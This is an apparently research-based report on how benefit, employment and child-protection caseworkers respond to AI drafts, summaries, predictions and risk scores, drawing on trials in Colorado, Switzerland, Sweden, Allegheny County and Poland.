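The closest evidence on AI-written drafts comes from people who decide benefit claims. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues found that the eight unemployment adjudicators used 22 percent of the model's draft questionnaires unchanged and discarded 1 percent almost entirely. Quality reviewers, who did not know who had written what, preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. The researchers report little evidence of overreliance or underreliance.

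The edits show that adjudicators read the drafts and improved them, but not that they noticed everything a draft had left out. Someone can correct five questions about why a claimant quit and still not realise that a sixth, about a sick child, is missing. Although a longer list can also lack the question that would decide the claim, the adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the model than without it (4.3 on average, compared with 3.8), which is some evidence that the drafts did not make them stop early.

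The nearest measured evidence on AI-written summaries again comes from asylum decisions. The Home Office gave decision-makers summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Decision-makers with summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a time saving of 32 percent. Of those surveyed, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information.

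The pilot could not test whether officials notice a bad summary, because specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The interviewed officials said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people cannot report being misled by an omission they did not notice.

Caseworkers who know the rules can catch a wrong statement much more easily than an omission. If a chatbot says that elderly clients cannot deduct medical travel, an experienced adviser may recognise the mistake, although the Los Angeles trial shows that people still often accept wrong answers. But if a summary leaves out a client's hospital visits, nothing prompts the adviser to apply the medical deduction, however well they know it. The summary still looks plausible because many clients have no medical costs.

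Several of the Home Office's interviewees complained that the summaries had no references to the relevant parts of the transcript. References would help an official check statements in the summary, but the official would still have to read the transcript to find out what was missing, and that would use up the time the summary had saved.

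## Field experiments with predictions shown to caseworkers

Caseworkers can check a summary or policy answer against the file or rule it describes, but they have to act on a prediction before anyone knows whether it is right. To study how caseworkers respond, researchers have shown them predictions for a random share of real cases. None of these trials tested decisions to award or refuse a benefit. The closest took place in Swiss job centres, where caseworkers advise people who receive unemployment benefit and can sanction those who do not meet their obligations.

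### The Fribourg experiment

The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg temporarily used an algorithm to predict how long each newly registered job-seeker would be out of work. The service wanted to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. The caseworkers decide how often to meet each job-seeker, how many job applications to require, whether to assign the person to a programme and when to impose sanctions.

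After the first meeting, the caseworker filled in a questionnaire about the person's motivation, self-confidence, salary expectations and job applications, and estimated how many days the person would need to find a job. The software then showed its prediction in a random half of cases. The screen gave the predicted number of days, a "barometer" and a sentence rating the risk of long unemployment from low to high, with the caseworker's own estimate alongside, according to the trial's entry in a public registry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (Arni, 2026).

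The predictions came from a proportional hazard model, which estimates how each characteristic raises or lowers a person's chance of leaving unemployment at any given time. The model had 12 versions for different combinations of age, gender and language region, each with about 250 variables. During calibration, the average error ranged from 58 to 93 days across versions. Many people in the training data were still unemployed when data collection ended after five months, so the developers filled in the missing durations from older records.

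The model did much worse in use. It explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' estimates explained 3.3 percent. When the model predicted that one person would be unemployed 100 days longer than another, the actual difference was about 4 days on average, compared with 33 days for the caseworkers' estimates. Both underestimated how long people would be unemployed, the model by 65 days on average and the caseworkers by 82.

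Arni and Körtner count about 60 percent of the predictions as helpful because they would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. Caseworkers underestimated durations so much that almost any longer prediction would often have met this low standard.

### More meetings for people with short predictions

Caseworkers gave more attention to people with short predicted durations, the opposite of the policy's aim. The table, calculated from Arni and Körtner's estimates, shows the effect of displaying the prediction.

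| Effect of showing the prediction | Predicted 90 days or less | Predicted 91 to 180 days | Predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in caseworker's estimate | −23.7 days | −5.7 days | +3.4 days |
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 points | −1.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Left unemployment for a job within 3 months | +6.6 points | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Left unemployment for a job within 12 months | +5.0 points | +2.7 points | −0.8 points |

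The evidence is strongest for second meetings. The effect was 7.0 percentage points larger for short predictions than for medium ones (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 12). Official guidelines recommended the fewest meetings, at least one every two months, for people who could easily find work, so these extra meetings went beyond the guidelines.

Exits to a job within three months followed the same pattern, with a difference of 7.4 points (interval about 1 to 14). Arni and Körtner also report faster exits within 12 months for this group, but that difference was only 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance. The quicker exits did not lead to lower earnings over the next two years.

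The effect on caseworkers' beliefs is less certain. Averaged over all predictions, caseworkers who saw one shortened their estimates by 7.6 days more than the control group did, a difference that is not statistically significant. Caseworkers gave their second estimate about three months after the first and had learned much more about the person's job search by then, so the change cannot be used as a measure of weight of advice. Only 37 percent of cases had both estimates, and people who found work quickly were probably less likely to be among them.

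Sanctions are the outcome closest to a benefit decision. Showing caseworkers the prediction changed the share of people sanctioned within 90 days by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Programme assignments and the number of required applications did not change noticeably either.

Caseworkers gave extra attention to people because they were labelled "easy", but the model was so inaccurate that these people were not much easier to place than others. Among job-seekers whose caseworkers saw no prediction, those with short and medium predictions found work within three months at almost the same rate. Because of this inaccuracy, following the policy's aim would also have sent extra support to people who mostly did not need it more than others.

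Some of the pattern could still be chance. Only one of four measures of caseworker behaviour changed. The researchers registered the trial in June 2026, more than ten years after *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015) reported on it for the Swiss government. The public registry entry lists counselling as an outcome but does not mention second meetings within 30 days or separate results by predicted duration. When Arni and Körtner used the exact number of predicted days instead of three categories, the effect on meetings had the same direction but was not statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis.

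### How a prediction can expose a caseworker to blame

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. The Swiss government assesses job centres with an index, half of which depends on how quickly people stop drawing benefits. In a survey they cite, 23 percent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57 percent had no written targets but discussed their performance with supervisors.

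When someone has been unemployed for eight months, a supervisor without a prediction cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult. A prediction gives the supervisor a benchmark. If the software predicted 60 days, the caseworker can less easily blame the circumstances. If it predicted 300 days, eight months looks like a good result. A caseworker who anticipates this will work harder on the case with the short prediction.

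In the formal model, *b* is the number of days the caseworker expects the person to be unemployed without extra effort, and *p* is the software's prediction. Effort *e* runs from 0 to 1 and reduces the expected duration to *b*(1 − *e*). Supervisors tolerate a duration of up to κ*p*, where κ (kappa) measures how lenient they are. To expect to meet the benchmark, the caseworker needs at least

e = 1 − κp / b

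Suppose κ is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days. A prediction of 80 days requires an effort of 0.2, a prediction of 50 requires 0.5, and a prediction of 120 requires none. But a caseworker who expects 250 days and sees a prediction of 50 would need an effort of 0.8, and might decide that blame is unavoidable. A second version of the model adds luck, so that effort only lowers the risk of missing the benchmark. Effort then makes the most difference when the expected duration is close to the benchmark. The response should therefore be strongest when the prediction and the caseworker's own estimate are both short.

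The next table tests this by splitting the effect on second meetings by the caseworker's own first estimate, again calculated from the published results.

| Caseworker's own estimate | Predicted 90 days or less | Predicted 91 to 180 days | Predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +12.9 points | +5.5 points | −3.6 points |
| 91 to 180 days | 0.0 points | −7.0 points | −0.5 points |
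| Over 180 days | +5.9 points | −2.2 points | +0.4 points |

The largest increase occurred where the model predicts it. However, the model does not explain the statistically significant fall of 7.0 points when both estimates were medium, because in the model the threat of blame can raise effort but not reduce it. Caseworkers may have had a fixed amount of time and moved some of it from these cases to others. The share of people with an early second meeting rose by only 0.9 points overall, which fits that explanation.

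The model also assumes that supervisors see the predictions when they judge results. Arni and Körtner do not show that supervisors in Fribourg used them this way. An earlier summary, *Algorithmic Predictions and Bureaucratic Behavior Adjustment* (Körtner and Arni, 2024), says only that blame avoidance and misaligned performance incentives "could" explain the behaviour. An agency could test the blame explanation by telling caseworkers, in a random half of cases, that supervisors will never see the prediction. If fear of blame causes the extra meetings, they should disappear in that half.

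A target can change how officials work even without a forecast of how difficult a case is. Peru's environmental enforcement agency attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised the share completed on time by about 4 percentage points (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). This makes the benchmark idea more plausible, but the trial did not test whether officials were responding to fear of blame.

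### Cream-skimming and the protection of a recommendation

A more familiar explanation is cream-skimming, in which caseworkers concentrate on people who are easy to place because this improves their results. Arni and Körtner argue that, even without an algorithm, cream-skimmers would favour people they themselves expected to find work quickly. But caseworkers in the control group did not hold more early meetings with such people.

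This is evidence against cream-skimming but does not rule it out. Caseworkers may have lacked confidence in their own estimates and started to favour easy cases only when the software seemed to identify them. They would have been most confident when the prediction agreed with their own estimate, so cream-skimming could also produce the large increase in the top left of the table. Only a test that varies what supervisors can see would distinguish between the two explanations.

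Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the software. Arni and Körtner contrast their results with Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges who followed the official recommendation had some protection from blame if the defendant later reoffended. Following a recommended action is the safe choice. The Fribourg software instead predicted a result, which a caseworker could miss even after doing everything properly. If an agency replaced a forecast with a recommendation, caseworkers who had felt pressure to beat the forecast might therefore feel pressure to follow the recommendation.

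### Was this a cognitive bias?

If caseworkers understood the predictions and spent more time on easy cases to protect themselves, they were responding sensibly to the way their agency assessed them, even though this worked against the policy. Training them to recognise cognitive bias would not help, because they made no error of perception or judgement. It might help to hide the predictions from supervisors, or to give caseworkers credit for helping people with long predictions.

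Caseworkers who believed the predictions made an error, since the predictions contained almost no information. But nobody had told them that, because the model's poor performance only became clear once people had found work or stayed unemployed. It would therefore be unfair to call their error automation bias.

Self-protection explains the caseworkers' behavior slightly better than misplaced trust does. After seeing the predictions, caseworkers changed whom they met but barely changed their own estimates. A caseworker who is worried about a supervisor has reason to act on a prediction without believing it. But the second estimates came too late, and from too few cases, to settle which explanation is right.

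The caseworkers may also have trusted the software more when it matched their own judgement, as the Dutch police officers did with advice. The increase in meetings was largest when the software confirmed the caseworker's optimism. This behaviour, too, could be reasonable, since two independent estimates that agree normally deserve more confidence than one. The Fribourg experiment is therefore much better evidence that a prediction can redirect caseworkers' effort than that cognitive bias caused the change.

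### A targeting tool that caseworkers ignored

In an earlier Swiss trial, caseworkers hardly responded to the predictions. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, tested software in 21 job centres in 2005. It predicted how many of the next 12 months each job-seeker would spend in stable employment if they started each type of programme, or none for now. One example screen showed predictions of 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The software showed the best options in green. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose one of these but let them decide.

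The researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to the software and 137 to work without it. They also calculated recommendations for the second group's clients but kept them hidden. In both groups, the caseworker's choice matched the software's top recommendation for 12 percent of job-seekers, and one of its best options for 29 percent. Access to the software therefore had no measurable effect on their choices. Without the control group, an agency might have mistaken the 12 percent for the share of recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

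Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 percent of job-seekers, and 15 percent of caseworkers never opened any. Even when Behncke and colleagues estimated the effect of opening a prediction, they found no overall increase in matches. They suggest that caseworkers were overconfident in their own experience or saw the software as a threat to their independence.

Caseworkers may also have disagreed with the software's goal. In a survey that Behncke and colleagues cite, around 40 percent of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation. Another 35 percent named long-term reintegration, and 25 percent named rapid reintegration. The software's only criterion was stable employment over the next year. A caseworker who sends a discouraged client on a course to rebuild confidence may have a good reason to ignore the software's advice.

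The trial cannot show whether ignoring the software was a mistake. To find out, the researchers would have had to get enough caseworkers to follow its advice and then measure whether those caseworkers' clients found more work. The result also does not demonstrate algorithm aversion, because the trial did not compare the software's advice with human advice.

The way the agencies introduced the tools may explain some of the difference between the two Swiss trials. In the 2005 trial, caseworkers had to log in to a separate website to see the predictions. In Fribourg, the predictions appeared in the official database after the caseworker had completed a questionnaire. Caseworkers there had largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until their supervisors made it almost mandatory. The supervisors' involvement may also have made caseworkers more aware of being watched.

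### Risk scores in child protection

Trials in US child protection are further from benefit decisions, but the work resembles an agency's choice of which claims to check. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reported families to investigate. The teams have a few minutes per report and refer about 30 percent for investigation. They do not decide whether the allegations are true.

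The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. If one child were picked at random from those later placed in foster care and another from those who were not, the first would have the higher score about 76 percent of the time. The scale is easy to misread, because a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of placement, while a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers apparently discussed only the scores.

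From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores available or hidden, and households kept the same assignment if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams did not have to look at the scores, but wrote them down in at least 73 percent of cases where scores were available.

Children whose scores were available to caseworkers went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, and none of the six was significant on its own in the full sample. The evidence that the scores protected children is therefore promising but not strong.

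Investigation rates were almost unrelated to the children's scores, whether or not teams could see the scores. The total number of investigations did not change when teams had access to the tool. An earlier draft reported that access made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills now attribute this result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that did not use the tool, and they have removed those children from the analysis.

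The scores may instead have changed what the teams paid attention to. Their notes mentioned family structure and changes over time more often when a score was available. Among the children they investigated, the share in whom the agency found injuries rose from 6 percent to about 11 percent. The children they chose not to investigate later had somewhat fewer maltreatment-related hospital visits. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time for the new allegation.

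If that is right, a low rate of agreement with a score can mean that workers are using it well. A child with a long history might score 20 even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as maltreatment, and a child with no history might score 1 even though the report alleges sexual abuse. The agency had trained workers with such examples before the trial. Benefit caseworkers could also treat a risk score as a reason to read the file carefully, if they knew just as clearly what the score left out.

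The trial also suggests that showing scores can reduce a racial disparity in human decisions. When scores were hidden, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk much more often than other children with similar scores, and this gap largely disappeared when scores were available. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

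In another trial, officials responded more directly to the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examined 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. Access to the score increased services and foster-care placements for children with the highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

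Fear of blame could explain why caseworkers shifted their attention towards children with high scores in Northampton and towards job-seekers with short predicted unemployment in Fribourg. People will ask why the agency did nothing if a child with a high score is later hurt, but few will be surprised if a job-seeker with a poor forecast stays unemployed. The Colorado result fits this explanation less well. Workers there could also have expected blame for ignoring a high score, yet they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, perhaps because of their training and because they decided as a group.

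### What random assignment establishes

Because assignment was random, differences larger than chance would produce must come from making the prediction available. They can't be explained by caseworkers looking at predictions mainly for people who would have had different results anyway. The trials provide much weaker evidence about why caseworkers responded as they did, because the researchers did not randomly vary supervision, training or workload.

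The Fribourg experiment also tested only predictions shown after caseworkers had recorded their own estimates. Caseworkers in both groups recorded estimates, so the experiment cannot show what effect the questionnaire itself had.

The two groups may also have affected each other. Each Fribourg caseworker handled cases with and without predictions, so extra meetings for one group could have taken time from the other, making the effect look larger than it was. If caseworkers applied what they learned from the predictions to everyone, the effect would look smaller. Behncke and colleagues randomised caseworkers partly to avoid this problem. Grimon and Mills looked for signs that families without scores fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found none, but their estimates were imprecise.

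The Fribourg experiment covered a single canton, with its own supervisors and a temporary system that many caseworkers disliked. The same forecast might have no effect in a job centre where nobody discusses individual results. The experiment also ended in 2014, and job centres now use different tools. Sweden's tool, for example, gives caseworkers a recommendation as well as a prediction, which could again protect caseworkers who follow official advice.

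A more accurate model would not necessarily solve the problem found in Fribourg. Supervisors would have more reason to hold caseworkers to its predictions, which could increase the pressure to succeed with easy cases. The people with long predictions would also be the ones who most needed help, so moving meetings away from them would do more harm than it did with a model that could barely tell them apart from anyone else.

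## Records of when caseworkers depart from recommendations

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses records from Sweden's Public Employment Service to compare what an algorithm recommended with what caseworkers did. The records cover 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. Every caseworker at the agency sees the algorithm's recommendation, so researchers have no comparison group that decides without one.

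These caseworkers have the power to decide whether an unemployed person searches for work alone or joins a support programme, such as coaching, vocational training or a language course. People must register with the agency to apply for unemployment insurance, but the caseworker's decision does not award or refuse it. The decision can still put the benefit at risk, because a separate unit may sanction someone who refuses a programme.

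The algorithm uses 26 facts to predict whether a person will find work within six months, and recommends programmes for those with the worst prospects. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. According to the agency, the algorithm classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The algorithm had little information on individuals and relied heavily on data about their postcodes.

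| Algorithm's recommendation | Caseworker chose search alone | Caseworker chose a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 4,270 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 1,443 |

Caseworkers overrode 13.5 percent of recommendations overall, including 9 percent of those to search alone and 54 percent of those for a programme. These figures involve some guesswork because the agency has no field for the final decision. Rambjer generally counts people as searching alone if they did not start a programme within three months, so a late start can look like an override.

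In borderline cases, the recommendation seems to have had no influence. Just above the algorithm's cutoff, the share of people recommended to search alone jumps from zero to 95 percent, but the share whom caseworkers left to search alone does not jump. Automation bias would produce the opposite. The result also means that an override may not be a considered rejection of advice, since a caseworker who never looks at the recommendation will sometimes depart from it too.

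### The outcome that nobody observes

Suppose the algorithm recommends that a woman look for work on her own, but the caseworker sends her on a course and she finds a job five months later. The records can't show whether she would have found one without the course. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They see the outcome without a programme only for people whom caseworkers didn't send to one. Caseworkers may have made that choice because those people seemed motivated, so their results are a poor guide to how everyone else would have done without a programme.

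Rambjer's solution relies on job-seekers being matched with caseworkers by chance, and on caseworkers making different decisions. Job-seekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet, so each caseworker gets a similar mix of people. But some caseworkers leave 71 percent of their job-seekers to search alone, while others leave 97 percent.

Differences between caseworkers can help estimate what would happen if they followed the algorithm strictly. In an invented example, the algorithm would leave a group of people to search for work alone. When caseworkers leave 80 percent of this group alone, 60 percent of the people left alone find work. When caseworkers leave 90 percent alone, 58 percent do. If the trend continues in a straight line, a caseworker who followed the algorithm strictly and left the whole group alone would see 56 percent find work.

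The method assumes that caseworkers affect people's job prospects only through this decision. That is plausible in Sweden, where private firms and other offices provide the help and a separate unit monitors job searches. The method also assumes a straight line, which is a bigger assumption. Rambjer tried another method without the straight line, supposing first that everyone with a missing outcome would have found work and then that nobody would. The resulting range was too wide to show whether the caseworkers or the algorithm did better.

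### What strict adherence would have produced

Rambjer measures targeting by need with the share of people left to search alone who find full-time work within six months. If two decision-makers leave equally many people alone, the one with the higher share better reserves programmes for those who would struggle. The share was 56.5 percent under the caseworkers' decisions and an estimated 56.6 percent if they had strictly followed the recommendations. However, the caseworkers left fewer people alone (87 percent, compared with 91), so they could have been more selective about whom they left. After adjusting for this difference, their discretion lowered the share by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

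The algorithm beat random selection by only 1.8 points, and caseworkers lost most of that small advantage. Rambjer's text puts them half a point below random selection, but the results table puts them half a point above it, which fits the other figures. The agency had also added cutoffs that changed with the length of unemployment, and these lost nearly as much as the caseworkers did. Without the cutoffs, the algorithm would have scored about 0.9 points higher.

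More overrides were also associated with lower employment overall. Full-time employment after six months would be 1.4 points lower for a caseworker with the average override rate than for one who never overrode the algorithm (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.4). After 12 months the estimated difference was about half as large and could easily be due to chance. Some early loss is normal because people on a course have less time to apply for jobs, but Rambjer attributes most of the six-month effect to which people the caseworkers chose, rather than how many they sent to programmes.

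A year may also be too short to judge a training course. The Danish study *What Works for the Unemployed*, which also used near-random assignment to caseworkers, found that classroom training raised employment by 29 percent two years after people lost their jobs. If the Swedish programmes took as long to work, some overrides that look like mistakes after six months might look sensible later.

The Swedish agency replaced this algorithm in April 2023. The new one classifies 74.9 percent of outcomes correctly and shows caseworkers which facts mattered most, so the 2022 results may not describe how they use it.

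### Overrides with a different aim

The Swedish government wants the agency to give priority to people at risk of long-term unemployment and also to raise employment. These aims conflict when a programme does more for someone with better prospects. Rambjer expresses the value of sending a person to a programme as

value = α(1 − y) + (1 − α)g

where *y* is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, *g* is how much the programme raises that chance, and α (alpha) is the weight on need, from 0 to 1.

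Suppose a programme would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20 to 22 percent and Erik's from 45 to 60 percent. If need and benefit count equally, Anna's place is worth 0.41 and Erik's 0.35, so Anna should go. If need has a weight of only 0.2, Anna's place is worth 0.18 and Erik's 0.23. A caseworker who sends Erik will score worse on targeting by need, even if they predicted both people's prospects perfectly.

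Some evidence suggests that caseworkers did have other aims. They had to record a reason whenever they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance. The table compares the employment rate of the people they then left to search alone with 55.6 percent, the rate Rambjer would expect if caseworkers had picked people at random.

| Recorded reason | People | Employment compared with benchmark |
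|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Has help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

When caseworkers wrote that someone was likely to find work, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot explain the whole shortfall. The evidence is weak because only 47 caseworkers gave that reason, and they may have been unusually good at predicting.

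The agency's guidelines generally exclude people who will soon start a job, sit on a company's board or already get help from a transition organisation, which employers and unions fund. These three reasons account for 73 percent of the overrides in the table, and the algorithm uses none of them as an input. A caseworker who followed the guidelines on board members lowered the measure of how well help was targeted by need, without misjudging anyone.

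But most overrides came with no recorded reason. About 62 percent of them moved people from searching alone to intensive support, a change the agency did not require caseworkers to explain. If caseworkers had been choosing the people who would benefit most, employment should have risen, but it did not within a year. Rambjer thinks caseworkers probably tried to weigh benefit against need and misjudged who would benefit. Inconsistent decisions with no particular aim would produce the same pattern, so the records do not establish a human-cognitive bias.

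### Immigrants and natives

The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives. Caseworkers assigned 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives to one. This narrowed the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6, mostly because caseworkers sent more natives to programmes than the algorithm recommended.

Rambjer finds that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants too often, given their job prospects. Under the standard used, each group should get programmes in inverse proportion to its chance of finding work without help. If 60 percent of natives and 50 percent of immigrants would find work without help, immigrants should get programmes 1.2 times as often. By this standard, the algorithm favoured immigrants by about 7 points.

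The yardstick probably overstates the bias, because the algorithm selects people with the worst prospects, and a modest difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in the share of each group at the extremes. Suppose prospects in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A perfect predictor could select 6.7 percent of one group and 15.9 percent of the other, very close to the algorithm's actual rates.

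Caseworkers could also have reduced the gap without noticing a bias, because following a system only some of the time shrinks the differences it produces. If they had overridden recommendations at their average rates, 9 and 54 percent, regardless of origin, they would have assigned programmes to about 15.1 percent of immigrants and 11.6 percent of natives, which alone would have cut the gap to 3.5 points.

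Narrowing the gap seems to have reduced employment. An average rate of overrides was associated with employment about 1.6 points lower among natives after six months. Employment was an estimated 0.9 points lower among immigrants, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether natives lost more.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

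Older evidence from child welfare is more favorable to overrides. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, review reports of possible neglect or abuse and recommend which families to investigate, and supervisors make the final decision. Like those in the Colorado child-protection trial, these decisions resemble benefit awards less than employment caseworkers' decisions do. Since August 2016, staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts outcomes such as a child's removal from home.

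For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool wrong values for some inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one, but the fault still gave researchers a rare chance to study real decisions in which they knew the software had erred.

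Staff paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. They still investigated around 45 percent of reports, but shifted towards families with high scores. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff had picked up on real problems.

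Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. They overrode this label more often when it was wrong, but still investigated 57 percent of the families who had it only because of the fault, compared with 66 percent of all families with the label. Below the top scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. The benefit equivalent would be a caseworker who is more likely to notice an error on an unflagged claim than to clear a false flag.

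De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the staff's success. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits may lack that skill. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had decided cases without them. This does not prove overreliance, because the scores may often have been right.

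### Racial gaps with and without discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, whereas the actual gap was 9 points.

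The county then supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that the main result still held.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
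| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the original data, the tool alone looked 4.5 points more accurate than staff with the tool. In the corrected data, it looked 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Selective labels also complicate the comparison. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so nobody knows what would have happened to children whom the tool would have selected but staff did not.

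As in Sweden, the smaller gap alone does not show that staff corrected a bias. The corrected totals are consistent with staff investigating about 63 percent of children above the threshold and 23 percent of those below it, regardless of race. The totals also can't show whether the smaller gap was fairer, because that depends on how much of the difference in scores reflected real danger to children.

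*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) measures whether the tool changed the gap that staff had produced without it, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Reports involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The table above shows a much smaller change, but it counts children instead of reports and covers a shorter period before the tool was introduced.

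The reduction was largest (6.0 points) among the highest-scoring reports, which are investigated unless a supervisor objects. The reduction lasted in that group, while the overall gap partly returned. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that this default limited the role of human bias. Two of them also co-wrote the report on the tool's development, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully rule out other changes in the county as an explanation. Still, scores also reduced a racial gap in Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in Colorado, though that reduction was among low-risk children.

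These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Staff using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, and probably a smaller one than staff had produced before they had it. Agencies will conclude that discretion makes decisions more equal if they cite only the first comparison, and that limiting discretion does if they cite only the second.

### When an override corrects an error

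The Swedish and Allegheny results are compatible because they measure different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues isolated cases in which the software was known to have produced faulty scores. Rambjer averaged over all overrides, most of which were made when the algorithm was working as designed. The same caseworkers could catch faulty scores and still judge ordinary cases less well than a working algorithm.

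Overrides seem most reliable when a caseworker knows a specific fact that is missing or wrong in the system. Allegheny's staff could see a family's history when the tool's data showed a zero, and Swedish caseworkers could learn that someone was starting a job next month. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, also found that counsellors in Flanders, Belgium, appear to have valuable information about job-seekers that the algorithm lacks.

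Overrides are more likely to add an error when caseworkers have to make a forecast, such as how much a course will help a stranger they have met once, remotely. Experience may not be enough to fix this, since the Swedish caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm had not served significantly longer than those who did not. Allegheny's staff did better than the Swedish caseworkers, but feedback cannot explain the difference because neither group learned how their cases turned out.

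An agency's average override rate therefore mixes decisions of very different quality. The agency could compare these decisions if it recorded a reason for every override, in both directions. The Swedish agency required reasons for only a small share. Benefit agencies can also deal with selective labels, where outcomes are observed only for the option chosen, more easily than employment services can. An auditor can re-examine a refused claim and establish what the claimant earned that month, but nobody can observe how a person sent on a course would otherwise have searched for work.

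## Interviews and transcripts of caseworkers at work

An agency's records can show how often caseworkers override a system but rarely why, so researchers have interviewed caseworkers and recorded their meetings. Poland's job centres are a useful case because staff there almost never overrode the computer, although many offices had a low opinion of it.

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The profile determined access to support programmes, not to unemployment benefit, which the job centres also paid. Only 17 percent of unemployed people received the benefit in 2012, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025).

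The algorithm gave points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. A caseworker, called a client counsellor, interviewed the person and entered the other 16. The points produced two scores, for "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the profile. The counsellor could accept the profile or change it.

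The consequences were large, as figures from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* and from Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, show.

| | First profile | Second profile | Third profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Qualified and active | Lacks some skills or education | Has a chronic illness, disability or addiction |
| Share of unemployed people | 2–5% | About two-thirds | About 30% |
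| Programmes available | Some | All | Almost none |
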